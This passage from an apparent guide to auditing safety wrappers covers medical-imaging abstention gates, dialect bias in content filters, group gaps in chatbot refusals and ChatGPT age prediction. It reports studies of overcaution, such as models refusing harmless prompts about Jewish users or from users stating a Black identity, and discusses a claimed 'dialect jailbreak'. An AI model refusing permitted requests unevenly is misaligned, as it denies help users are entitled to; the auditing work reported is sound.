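| Gate for inherited diseases, by ethnicity | 32% for Asian and mixed patients | 20% for White patients |
| Gate for inherited diseases, by gene | 73% for *RDH12* | 7% for *PRPH2* |
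| Comparison of clinics | 42.5% in primary care | 14.5% in specialty clinics |

The worst-off group was older people in the diabetes programme and children with the gate for inherited diseases. An auditor therefore can't assume that a group at risk in one clinic will be at risk in another. The widest gap was between two genes rather than between demographic groups.

The specialty clinics in the last row had a trained photographer, while medical assistants took the pictures in primary care. Hunfeld and colleagues also found large differences between staff. One nurse failed to get a full set of images from 15.8% of patients and another from 3.3%. When a medical student learned to use the camera, the share of rejected images fell from 47% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 19% after a break of more than six months. According to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic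 Retinopathy*, a system tested at several sites in Thailand rejected between 8% and 39% of images, partly because of poor lighting. An auditor should therefore record the site, camera and operator for each rejected image, because an apparent gap between ethnic groups might be caused by differences between clinics.

People can also be harder to photograph for reasons unrelated to AI. In *UK Biobank retinal imaging grading*, participants without a readable image in at least one eye were older, more deprived and more likely to be male and non-White. They also had higher rates of every medical condition the researchers considered. A gate that removes people like these is likely to inflate the model's selective accuracy.

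#### Whether the gate was right

A high rejection rate doesn't prove over-blocking, because the images may be unreadable. An auditor can check by asking specialists to judge the same images without seeing the gate's decision. In the German study, ophthalmologists could read images that the system had rejected in about 5% of cases, so most rejections seem to have been justified. A more lenient gate would have helped few of these patients. Widening their pupils or letting staff retake a bad picture, which the study didn't allow, would probably have helped more.

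Other gates have been much too strict or much too lax. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of AI screening for retinopathy, describes one study in which the AI called 36% of images ungradable and an ophthalmologist only 16%. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, the software rejected no images, while human reviewers judged 18.6% ungradable. The patients in those ungradable images were 63 on average, compared with 59 for the whole sample. The software missed 5 of 19 cases of retinopathy overall, and 3 of 15 after the researchers removed the poor images. There were too few cases to tell how much harm the software caused by accepting poor images.

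There is much less evidence on skin photographs. Jalaboi, Winther and Galimzianova (2023), in *Explainable Image Quality Assessments in Teledermatological Photography*, built a gate that gives reasons for rejecting a picture, such as blur, bad framing or bad lighting. They note that up to half of the pictures patients send have quality problems. A gate that checks lighting might reject pictures of darker skin more often. To find out, an auditor would have to measure rejection rates by skin tone in the clinic's own data. The same applies to gates for X-rays.

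#### What happens after a rejection

Hunfeld and colleagues compared IDx-DR's grades with an ophthalmologist's examination. The two agreed exactly for 54.2% of patients who got a result from IDx-DR, but for only 34.2% of everyone the ophthalmologist examined. The lower figure counts each missing result as a failure, which is fair if the patient goes home without a diagnosis but too harsh if an eye doctor sees them soon afterwards.

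In England's national screening programme, human graders read every set of images, and the proposed role for AI is to clear the low-risk ones. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, tested eight commercial systems on 201,438 screening visits in London. If a system finds signs of disease or can't read the images, a human grades them. Sending too many images to graders therefore takes up their time but doesn't deprive patients of a diagnosis. The greater danger is that the system wrongly clears someone, who then gets no human check.

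For moderate-to-severe retinopathy, the researchers found no systematic differences by ethnicity, sex or deprivation. Each system's sensitivity typically varied by less than 2 percentage points between groups, but by up to 7 when older age groups were included. AI alone doesn't explain this age gap, because human graders also did worse with older patients. In two London programmes, first-line graders referred 99.4% of patients under 30 with the most serious active disease, but only 91.7% of those aged 75 or over.

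Some systems also cleared images that human graders had found ungradable. One of them, MONA, flagged 76% of patients aged 75 or over who had disease serious enough to refer. When the researchers included patients with ungradable images, the figure fell to 59%. Among patients under 30, it fell only from 90% to 87%. An audit that left out the ungradable images would have missed much of the risk to older people.

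False alarm rates varied more. Among patients who didn't need a referral, DRISTi 2.0 flagged 54% of White patients and 38% of Black patients, while EyeArt flagged 36% and 48%. Only 8 of the 25 companies invited took part, so the results may not apply to the other products.

A gate can also work well for nearly everyone. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that a newer retinal system gave a result for 95.8% of participants, using drops to widen the pupil in 15.5% of eyes. There were no significant differences by race, ethnicity or sex, though the smallest groups may have had too few people to reveal a modest gap.

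### Gaps already present in chest X-ray models

An auditor needs to know how many diagnoses the base model would have missed in each group before attributing missed diagnoses to a wrapper. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) provided early evidence that miss rates can differ widely between groups even without a wrapper. They trained models on three public collections of chest X-rays and on a combined set of 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. For each group, they measured how often the models gave the label "no finding" to patients with at least one abnormality.

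In the collection with the most demographic information, the models missed abnormalities more often in women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients with more than one of these traits. For example, it was higher for Hispanic women than for White women.

The pattern was different in the collection from the US National Institutes of Health, where men and people over 80 had the highest rates. The institutes' hospital admits only patients with illnesses its doctors are studying, and the estimate for people over 80 came from very few images.

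The groups with more missed abnormalities generally had fewer false alarms, so the models weren't simply making more mistakes of every kind about them. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues interpret this as selective underdiagnosis. Using one cutoff for everyone may explain part of it. If fewer people in a group are sick, a model will tend to give its members lower risk scores, and a single cutoff will then miss more of the sick ones. This seems especially likely to contribute to the higher miss rate among people under 20, who had far fewer abnormalities.

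The labels may also be unreliable. Software extracted them from radiologists' reports, and nobody had checked whether it worked equally well for every group. If the radiologists missed more disease in some groups, the labels would contain the same errors, and the true gaps could be larger than the study found.

Later work has made the problem look harder to fix. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang and Dullerud, 2022) compared nine methods on two of the same collections. The methods that made performance more equal did so by making it worse for every group. Methods meant to help the worst-off group did no better than balancing the training data. The groups in the 2021 study are a good place to start an audit, but the newer work on enlarged hearts, described earlier, found wider gaps between clusters of similar images.

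Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues didn't test a confidence threshold. A threshold could narrow or widen these gaps, depending on how confident the model is when it misses an abnormality.

### How clinicians respond when the model abstains

Many estimates of how well a human fallback will work assume that clinicians decide as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states and 45 cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. For each case, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were contributing, and chose treatments. A patient could have any combination of the three, so the 45 cases required 135 predictions.

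Each clinician first judged three cases without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned the clinicians to two groups for the next six cases. One group saw every prediction, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions the researchers had chosen to hide.

The model was right on about 10% of these 28 hidden predictions. The results below cover only those 28, with 95% intervals in brackets.

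| | No AI | Poor predictions shown | Poor predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% (56–75) | 56% (46–66) | 64% (54–73) |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% (54–73) | 53% (42–63) | 58% (47–67) |
| Missed diagnoses, among patients with the condition | 39% (30–48) | 44% (35–54) | 46% (37–56) |
| False alarms, among patients without it | 27% (14–45) | 43% (25–62) | 21% (10–37) |

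Hiding bad advice brought diagnostic accuracy almost back to where it was without AI, but missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46% while false alarms fell. That 18% relative increase in missed diagnoses wasn't statistically significant. Missed treatments rose by 35% in relative terms, which was significant.

Suppose clinicians judge 100 patients with a condition and 100 without it. At these rates, they would make 66 mistakes without AI (39 missed diagnoses and 27 false alarms) and 67 when they know the model has abstained (46 missed diagnoses and 21 false alarms). Accuracy would be almost the same, but seven more patients with the condition would go undiagnosed.

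The subgroup that fared worse in this study was patients who needed treatment. Jabbour and colleagues didn't compare patients by race, sex or age, so the study isn't evidence of harm to any demographic group. A group with more sick patients among the cases handed to clinicians could have more of the extra misses, but an auditor would have to check whether it does.

#### Why clinicians missed more

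The researchers suggest several reasons. Clinicians may have taken the model's abstention as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to correctly answer a question about what the message meant before continuing. They may also have focused on the conditions for which the model still showed a prediction. And they rated cases as slightly harder when the model abstained, which may have changed how they reasoned. The researchers didn't test which explanation was right.

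Clinicians' training may matter too. When the model's poor predictions were visible, diagnostic accuracy fell by 21 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 6 points among physicians. Hiding the predictions recovered 15 points for the first group and 4 for the second. The study was too small to test the difference between the two groups, but auditors still have reason to check each site separately if staffing differs between sites.

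#### How much a real threshold could achieve

Hiding the poor predictions still gave the highest overall diagnostic accuracy. On the other 107 predictions, where the model was right 91% of the time, clinicians' accuracy was 80% without AI and 85% or 86% with it. Weighting both sets by their number of predictions gives an overall accuracy of about 77% without AI, 79% with every prediction visible and 81% with the poor ones hidden.

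A real confidence threshold would probably do worse. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, and no hospital can do that for a new patient. An ordinary threshold would miss some bad predictions and hide many good ones.

A rough calculation suggests that hiding a model's predictions from clinicians helps only when fewer than about 60% of them are right. Hiding predictions that were right 10% of the time raised clinicians' accuracy by 8 points. Hiding predictions that were right 91% of the time would presumably have lowered it by about 5 points, by returning clinicians to their unaided accuracy. The 60% figure assumes that the effect changes steadily between those two cases, and the intervals are wide, so it is only a guide. In the worked example earlier, the base model was right on 83% of the rare group's intercepted cases. A wrapper that hid answers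 that accurate would probably do harm.

The study was an online survey, and clinicians may behave differently with real patients or after more practice with the tool. A hospital can run a similar test with its own staff. The test should use the exact abstention message they will see and count missed diagnoses and false alarms separately.

### Whether the handover helps each group

Even if clinicians behave as they would without AI, they may be worse than the model on the cases it hands over. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and has learned that it often fails on melanomas without pigment. It hands these cases to a doctor who is even less accurate on them, so the handoff leads to more errors even though the wrapper correctly identified the model's weakness.

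The paper likewise argues that if a doctor's decisions are biased against a group, a less biased model should hand that doctor fewer of the group's cases. Some newer methods try to account for this during training.

Direct evidence from clinical deferral is scarce. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) points out that existing fairness benchmarks for medical images don't include deferral to humans, while benchmarks for human-AI cooperation don't measure fairness. A developer could therefore do well on both kinds of benchmark without finding out whether deferral harms a particular group.

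Some evidence suggests that AI screening can help a group that ordinary care serves badly. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026), African American patients with diabetes at several primary care sites were more likely to get a referral for an eye exam if an AI tool had screened them. The researchers describe the findings as exploratory. They also compared screening with and without the tool, which can't isolate the effect of handing uncertain cases to a clinician. To know whether patients' health benefited, an auditor would need to know how many of those referred went to the exam and how many had eye disease.

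## Checking content filters for uneven blocking of users

Unlike clinical records, which usually contain a diagnosis and some facts about the patient, requests to a chatbot or an image generator come without a correct label for whether they should be blocked, and often without any record of the user's dialect or background. An auditor can avoid both problems with a matched-prompt test, which submits two versions of the same request to a filter and compares how often the filter blocks each one.

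### How a matched-prompt test works

The auditor collects some harmless requests and some harmful ones, then rewrites each so that only one thing changes, such as the dialect or the name of a group. For the harmless requests, the auditor compares false-positive rates (FPR), the share of harmless text that the filter blocks. For the harmful ones, the comparison is between detection rates, also called true-positive rates (TPR):

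ΔFPR = FPR(dialect) − FPR(standard)

ΔTPR = TPR(dialect) − TPR(standard)

Both versions in each pair ask for the same thing, so a difference in content can't explain a difference in blocking. The pairs also suit McNemar's test, which uses only those where the filter blocked one version but not the other.

An audit needs to measure how often the filter blocks harmful prompts as well as harmless ones. Suppose a filter blocks 10 percentage points more of the harmless prompts in one dialect than in others. If it also blocks 10 points more of the harmful ones, it is stricter with that dialect, and a different threshold for that dialect might make the rates more equal. If it blocks fewer of the harmful ones, it is worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones in that dialect, and no change of threshold will fix both errors.

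The auditor also has to choose whether to vary the dialect a message is written in, the group the writer says they belong to, or the group the message is about. A filter that handles one of these fairly may not do so for the others.

Researchers found problems of this kind in 2018 and 2019. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) recount in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* that toxicity classifiers learned from skewed training data to treat identity terms as signs of harm, so they flagged harmless text that mentioned protected groups. Kim and colleagues cite studies from the same period that found moderation systems were prone to flagging African American English as offensive.

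### Dialects and image generators

Kim and colleagues ran a large matched-prompt test in August 2026. They took 4,616 prompts in Standard American English (2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful) and had a language model rewrite each one in five other dialects, producing 23,080 dialect prompts.

The study tested three filters that read the text of a prompt. NSFW-T is an open classifier, LatentGuard compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts, and the OpenAI Moderation API is a commercial service.

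| Dialect of English | Harmless prompts NSFW-T flagged | Harmful prompts NSFW-T caught | Harmful prompts LatentGuard caught | Harmful prompts OpenAI's filter caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 71.6% | 37.3% | 30.0% |
| African American Vernacular | 32.4% | 88.1% | 52.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 76.1% | 45.2% | 28.2% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | 74.1% | 41.9% | 28.5% |
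| Indian | 15.7% | 69.4% | 34.6% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 73.2% | 41.7% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T blocked far too many harmless prompts in two of the dialects. OpenAI's filter almost never flagged a harmless prompt in any dialect, but it missed more of the harmful ones in most of them. An auditor who tested only harmless prompts would have found nothing wrong with OpenAI's filter.

Kim and colleagues count LatentGuard as a third kind of failure because it flagged more harmful prompts in most dialects, but catching more harmful prompts isn't an error in itself. With African American Vernacular English, LatentGuard's false-positive rate also rose from 3.8% to 8.1%, which suggests a stricter standard. It worked better with Chicano English, catching more of the harmful prompts and flagging slightly fewer of the harmless ones.

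#### Why the overall rate hides the problem

NSFW-T's false-positive rate was 15.58% in Standard American English and 43.75% in Chicano English. If 2% of harmless traffic were in Chicano English and the rest in Standard American English, the overall rate would be

0.98 × 15.58% + 0.02 × 43.75% = 15.27% + 0.88% ≈ 16.1%

Out of 100,000 harmless prompts, 2,000 would be in Chicano English. The filter would block 875 of those, compared with about 312 if it treated them like the others. The total blocked would rise from 15,580 to 16,143, an increase a developer could easily attribute to a slightly different mix of requests.

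#### Is it dialect or just unusual text?

Kim and colleagues tested whether filters react to any unfamiliar spelling rather than to dialect. They added random typos to the Standard American English prompts until a text model scored them as far from the originals as the dialect versions were. The typos changed NSFW-T's false-positive rate by less than half a point, so they explain almost none of the 28-point rise for Chicano English. One harmless prompt about a boy on a skateboard scored 0.05 for toxicity in Standard American English, 0.04 with typos and 0.92 in African American Vernacular English.

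The typos explain more of the results for the other two filters. Where dialects raised LatentGuard's false-positive rate, typos alone raised it by at least most of that amount. Detection by OpenAI's filter fell 4.6 points in Jamaican English, and typos accounted for 2.8 of those points. Speakers of Jamaican English get less protection whatever the cause, but the cause affects which fix would help. Training on misspelled text might recover much of the OpenAI filter's lost detection, but it would do little for NSFW-T.

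#### Dialects with no penalty

NSFW-T treated Indian English almost exactly like Standard American English, but it flagged about half as many harmless prompts in Jamaican English. Combining the five dialects into one "non-standard" group would have hidden these differences.

The result for Indian English is less reassuring for the harmful prompts because the rewriting barely changed them. They scored 0.97 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. The harmless prompts changed about as much as those in Singaporean English (0.75 and 0.74), so the lack of a penalty for harmless prompts in Indian English is more informative.

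One filter can also penalize a dialect that another does not. PromptGuard adds a trained safety signal to the text before the image generator uses it. It made images depart substantially from harmless requests in about 20% of cases in Standard American English, 40% in Indian English and 47% in Jamaican English. Kim and colleagues warn that this measure is coarse because a change of style or layout can also count as a departure.

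Safe Latent Diffusion, a different safety method that steers the image while the generator is producing it, disrupted fewer than 1% of harmless requests in every dialect. But when the unprotected generator produced harmful images, Safe Latent Diffusion left 54% to 88% of them harmful, depending on the dialect and the classifier that judged the images, compared with 1% to 15% for PromptGuard. A safety method that rarely changes the outcome will look fair on harmless requests because it disrupts few of them in any dialect.

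#### What retraining changed

Kim and colleagues then trained new filters of the same type as NSFW-T and varied how much of the training data was in Standard American English. The table shows results from ordinary training, averaged over ten runs. Each group is one combination of dialect and label, such as harmless prompts in Chicano English.

| Standard American English in the training data | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group | Average gap in false-positive rate |
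|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.0% | 68.2% | 11.5 points |
| 99.5% | 97.7% | 84.6% | 5.2 points |
| 99% | 99.95% | 99.5% | 0.1 points |
| One sixth (equal shares) | 100.0% | 99.95% | 0.0 points |

A filter trained without any text in the other dialects was 95% accurate on average but only 68% accurate on its worst group. Making 1% of the training data dialect text, or roughly 40 prompts, almost closed the gap. Kim and colleagues describe a fully balanced dataset as impractical to collect for marginalised dialects, but judging by their figures, a developer may not need one.

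At 99.5%, the researchers also showed the model equal numbers of examples from each group during training, which raised accuracy in the worst group to 90.8%. Group DRO, which concentrates on the group with the largest loss, raised it to 91.5%. The results varied by 17 to 20 points between runs, so these differences are weak evidence for either method.

Near-perfect accuracy also suggests that the task was easier than real filtering. The harmless and harmful prompts came from different collections, so the filters could have learned differences in style between them. A single language model wrote all the dialect versions.

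#### Limits of machine-translated prompts

No native speakers wrote or checked the prompts. Kim and colleagues had another language model translate every dialect prompt back into Standard American English, and an automated judge found that 98.5% of the translations had the same content as the originals. They say the prompts may not represent how any community writes.

Back-translation can miss a change that matters to a filter. In the skateboard example, "dynamic jump trick" became "a sick jump trick", and a filter might react to the word "sick". Translating the prompt back could remove the word and make the two versions look equivalent.

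Chicano English had the largest penalty and also the least certain translations. The judge confirmed the same content for 93.2% of its harmless prompts, the lowest share for any dialect. Even if the filter had wrongly flagged all of the other 6.8% because of bad translations, most of the 28-point rise would remain. Still, anyone auditing a product for these users should ask speakers of the dialect to write harmless requests first and then translate those into the standard form.

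### Filters and guardrails on web text

Filters also act on text about people, whoever wrote it. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested seven systems on sentences from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. Four were pretraining filters, which developers use to remove text before training a model. The other three were guardrail models, which check requests and replies once a model is in use. Only guardrails are safety wrappers, but both kinds can make the same mistakes about a group.

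The table shows the share of sentences each system flagged, by the group they mentioned.

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Western Europe | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase (list of slurs) | 5.7% | 3.5% | 15.1% | 0.2% |
| Shutterstock (list of sexual words) | 48.5% | 76.8% | 46.4% | 99.3% |
| Dolma (toxicity classifier) | 23.0% | 20.5% | 29.0% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT (abuse classifier) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
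| Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 6.5% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 26.9% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 37.9% | 98.7% |

All three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people. The very high figures for Central America may result from how the researchers chose the sentences rather than from a broken system.

#### Rates among sentences that a filter had already flagged

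According to Stranisci and colleagues, the rates come from 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. Rates calculated this way can rank groups in the wrong order. Suppose a crawl has 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. The filters flag 100 sentences about group A, 90 of them because of the sexual word list, and 400 about group B, 200 of them because of the list. Among flagged sentences, the list's rate is higher for group A (90% versus 50%), even though the list flags a larger share of all sentences about group B (20% versus 9%).

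Among flagged sentences, the word list's rate is 90% for group A and 50% for group B. Among all sentences, it is 9% for group A and 20% for group B.

The 99.3% for Central America therefore means that nearly all the sentences in this sample contained a sexual word, not that the word list would remove nearly every sentence about Central Americans. The sample may have included a lot of pornography or advertising for sex work, which guardrails would probably also flag.

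The published rates don't fully match the paper's description, either. If every sentence had triggered at least one filter, the four filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%. For cisgender people, they add up to about 77%. The analysis may have included some sentences that no filter flagged, or the researchers may have used different thresholds at different stages. Either would make comparisons between groups harder to interpret.

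#### Why a flag rate isn't a false-positive rate

A flag rate counts correct and incorrect flags together. If h is the share of a group's text that is harmful, then

flag rate = h × TPR + (1 − h) × FPR

Suppose a filter catches 80% of harmful text and wrongly flags 10% of harmless text, whichever group the text is about. If 10% of the text about one group is harmful, the filter flags 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10%, or 17%, of it. If half the text about another group is harmful, perhaps because that group gets more abuse online, the filter flags 45%. The flag rates differ by 28 percentage points even though the filter's error rates are the same for both groups.

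In a matched-prompt test, h is the same for both versions of each prompt, so this problem doesn't arise. With ordinary web text, someone has to label the sentences.

Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students review 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the guardrails flagged. One sentence they would have kept described a story's characters, including an African American drag queen.

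These figures don't supply the missing false-positive rates. The researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the sample overstates how often a typical flag is wrong. The students also judged whether keeping a sentence in a training set would do more harm than removing it, rather than whether the sentence itself was harmful. They sometimes kept advertisements for sex work because removing them would make sex workers less visible. The students agreed with each other on 85% of sentences.

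The paper doesn't break down the verdicts by group, so it doesn't show whether the systems wrongly flagged transgender people more often. To find out, an auditor could draw a random sample of sentences about each group from the whole crawl, have several people label them without seeing the systems' decisions, and compare how often the systems flagged harmless sentences about each group.

### Refusals by group

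Chatbots also refuse requests because of their own training, with no filter involved. An auditor should therefore measure these refusals separately from filter blocks, though users usually can't tell the two apart.

#### Adjusting for toxic prompts

Al Hasan and Biswas measured how often 21 open models refused harmless prompts and how often they complied with harmful ones. On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless prompts and complied with 0.3% of harmful ones. Airavata, a model from India, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. Across all the models, the correlation between the two error rates was close to zero, so models that refused more harmless prompts were not generally better at refusing harmful ones.

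Benchmarks often contain more toxic prompts about some groups than about others, which inflates those groups' refusal rates. The study adjusts for this by calculating what a group's refusal rate would be if its prompts had the same mix as the whole benchmark:

adjusted rate = (refusal rate on the group's toxic prompts × overall toxic share) + (refusal rate on its harmless prompts × overall harmless share)

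Suppose 70% of the prompts about one group are toxic, compared with 50% overall, and a model refuses 20% of the group's toxic prompts and 5% of its harmless ones. The raw refusal rate is 15.5%, but adjusting to the overall 50% share of toxic prompts lowers it to 12.5%, so 3 points come from the mix of prompts. In the study, this difference reached 1.16 points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 points for Teuken, a European model, which is enough to change a comparison between groups with similar rates.

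Some gaps remained when the researchers looked only at harmless prompts. On ToxiGen, a benchmark of statements about minority groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos, compared with 8.6% across all groups. In one case, Llama-3-8B refused to answer someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. People who write about their own community are probably among those most affected by such mistakes.

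The models also protected some groups less well than others against harmful prompts. Airavata complied with 9.0% of harmful prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group in any model. The researchers conclude that models generally protect disabled people less well, but the evidence is mixed, since DeepSeek-R1-7B complied most often with harmful prompts about Jewish people (0.59%).

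Differences that small depend heavily on which AI judge rates the replies. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.11% of harmful prompts according to one judge and 1.12% according to another. The judges agreed much more closely about refusals, so the results for harmless prompts are more reliable. But those prompts weren't matched across groups, so the statements about one group may have been more provocative than those about another.

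#### The same harmful request about different groups

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, avoided that problem by putting the names of 41 groups into the same 800 harmful requests. A model should refuse all of these, so a lower refusal rate means weaker protection.

The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, which newer models have since replaced. They refused most often when the target was Mexican, Jewish, Muslim or transgender, and least often when it was American, Canadian, French or Taoist. For example, one model refused to list stereotypes about Mexicans and then listed some about French people. For GPT-4o, however, the differences by gender weren't statistically significant.

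Groups that face more abuse generally got more protection, so a demand for equal refusal rates could be met by protecting those groups less. It would be better to equalize the rates by refusing all the requests. When a filter blocks too little, it harms the people the text targets, who may never use the chatbot and so can't complain about it.

In a small test, the researchers also ran Gemini with its adjustable safety filter off, and then with the filter set to block text with a high probability of harm. The mix of refusals and compliant answers hardly changed, which suggests that the gaps came mainly from the model itself.

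#### Sounding like a group and claiming to belong to it

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared how models respond when a user states an identity and when a user writes in a dialect. They asked two models to complete harmless sentences from Wikipedia on topics such as politics and religion. Some prompts began with a statement such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others included no identity statement but gave the instruction in African American Vernacular English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

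One model, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused. With Gemma-3-12B, stating a Black identity raised the probability of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points compared with stating a White one, while stating a Singaporean identity lowered it by 1.8 points. The researchers estimate that using a dialect cut refusals to near zero, which they call a "dialect jailbreak".

The counts support a narrower claim. Each condition had about 2,200 prompts, and nearly all the refusals were indirect, such as requests for the full prompt.

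| Prompt | Indirect refusals by Gemma | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English, user says he is Black | 630 | 29% |
| African American Vernacular English, no stated identity | 116 | 5% |
| Standard English, no stated identity | 95 | 4% |
| Singlish, no stated identity | 16 | 1% |

A fair test compares a dialect with Standard English that also doesn't state the user's identity. In that test, Singlish reduced refusals, but African American Vernacular English didn't. Most of the apparent effect of dialect came from leaving out the sentence about the user's identity.

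It's also doubtful that the refusals were mainly about safety. Only 38 of 1,743 were outright refusals, and replies requesting the full prompt may have come from a misreading of an incomplete sentence. The gap between Black and White users is harder to explain this way, because their prompts differed by a single word. Whatever the reason, people who said they were Black had to ask again more often.

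The dialect prompts had the same weakness as those in the image-generator audit. The researchers wrote them with help from a language model, and only the instruction was in dialect. The results show how Gemma responds to a few well-known markers, such as "I'ma" and "leh", but real users may write quite differently.

### Age estimation in ChatGPT

Some filters classify users rather than individual requests. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. The model uses the age the user gave, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active and how usage changes over time. If the estimate is uncertain, the system applies the protections for teenagers, which limit content such as graphic violence and sexual or violent role play. Constantin (2026) writes in *ChatGPT for Teens* that,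 since August 2026, every account the system identifies as under 18 has gone into a separate teen version.

If the system mistakes a teenager for an adult, the teenager misses the extra protections. An adult mistaken for a teenager loses access to some content until they prove their age.

The best available figure for the first error comes from a Wall Street Journal report. According to The Decoder's summary, the system classed minors as adults about 12% of the time, and ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, which would imply around 12 million teenagers without the protections. The estimate dates from when OpenAI was planning an "adult mode", and the company has kept refining the system, so the current rate may differ.

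TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints of the second error from adults stuck in the teen version, but complaints can't show how common the problem is. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, says the prediction "is not perfect", but neither it nor OpenAI's announcement gives an error rate for adults or a breakdown by age, language, country or disability.

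An invented example shows why the missing rate matters. Out of 1,000 users, 100 are minors, and the system wrongly treats 12 of them as adults. If it also wrongly treats 3% of the 900 adults as minors, the teen version will have 88 minors and 27 adults, so almost a quarter of its users will be adults. An overall rate of 3% could also hide a much higher rate in a small group.

Based on the signals, the first groups to check could be adults with new accounts, adults who use ChatGPT at unusual hours and teachers who discuss schoolwork, since they might all look younger than they are. These are guesses, and only OpenAI has the data to test them.

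#### What a misplaced adult has to do

Adults can leave the teen version by sending a live selfie or a photo of a government ID to Persona, an outside company. OpenAI called its age checks "a privacy compromise for adults" in an announcement quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. The burden is heavier for adults who have no ID or don't want to share one. Verification also isn't available to every account, according to OpenAI's help page.

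The selfie check needs its own audit because estimating age from a face can also go wrong. An auditor should record how many misplaced adults in each group try to verify their age, how many succeed and how long it takes, since counting only those who succeed would leave out everyone who gave up.

People who verify their age are also a poor sample for measuring the original error. Many of them did so because the system had put them in the wrong age group, and OpenAI stops running age prediction on their accounts afterwards. It would be better to recruit adults and teenagers from each group, confirm their ages independently and compare the confirmed ages with the system's predictions.

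#### Missed warnings in the teen version

Putting a teenager in the teen version of ChatGPT doesn't guarantee that its protections work. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teen version launched (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*). Testers posing as teenagers discussed self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for up to an hour on accounts linked to a parent, and the system did not alert the parent.

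Some other protections worked, and a handful of long conversations can't give a reliable rate of missed alerts. Testers could extend this work with matched prompts that describe the same crisis in different dialects and languages. The test should also include harmless conversations about sad books or health lessons, because false alerts could needlessly expose teenagers' private conversations to their parents.

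### Rerouted chats and refused specialists

When a filter sends a chat to another model, the auditor can use the paired comparison described earlier, judging both models' answers to the same intercepted requests. Average figures for all users, like those Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5, don't show how often the filter will interrupt a virologist's legitimate work.

To measure the effect on specialists, an auditor could collect ordinary work questions from virologists, toxicologists and people who defend computer networks. Independent experts would first remove any questions the filter should block. For each field, the auditor would then report the share of the remaining questions that the filter intercepts and how much worse the substitute's answers are.

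The auditor can also add a line such as "I'm a toxicologist" to half of the questions to see whether it changes the filter's decision. If it doesn't, that may be deliberate, because anyone can claim to be a toxicologist. Specialists would then need some other way to prove who they are, and the audit should check how many of them can use it.

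## Checking safety constraints and shields in reinforcement learning

Developers can limit the danger from a program that acts repeatedly, such as an insulin controller, by constraining the policy it learns during training or by using a shield to check its actions once it is in use. Either method can keep the average risk low while a small group faces a much higher risk.

### Limits on average cost

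A policy picks an action a in each state s, and training gives it a reward for good results. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which goes up when something dangerous happens.

A constrained Markov decision process combines the two. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probability of moving from one state to another, a reward function R, a cost function C, a cost limit d and a discount factor γ, which gives less weight to later steps. The aim is to find the policy with the highest

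E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)]

that also satisfies

E[Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

E is the average over all episodes, where an episode is one complete run, such as a day of insulin treatment. The second line is an expected-cost constraint, which limits the average total cost but not the cost to any one patient.

Suppose an episode costs 1 if it is dangerous and 0 if it isn't, with no discounting, and the limit is 4%. Among 95% of patients, 2% of episodes are dangerous. Among the other 5%, the figure is 40%. The average is

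0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 1.9% + 2.0% = 3.9%

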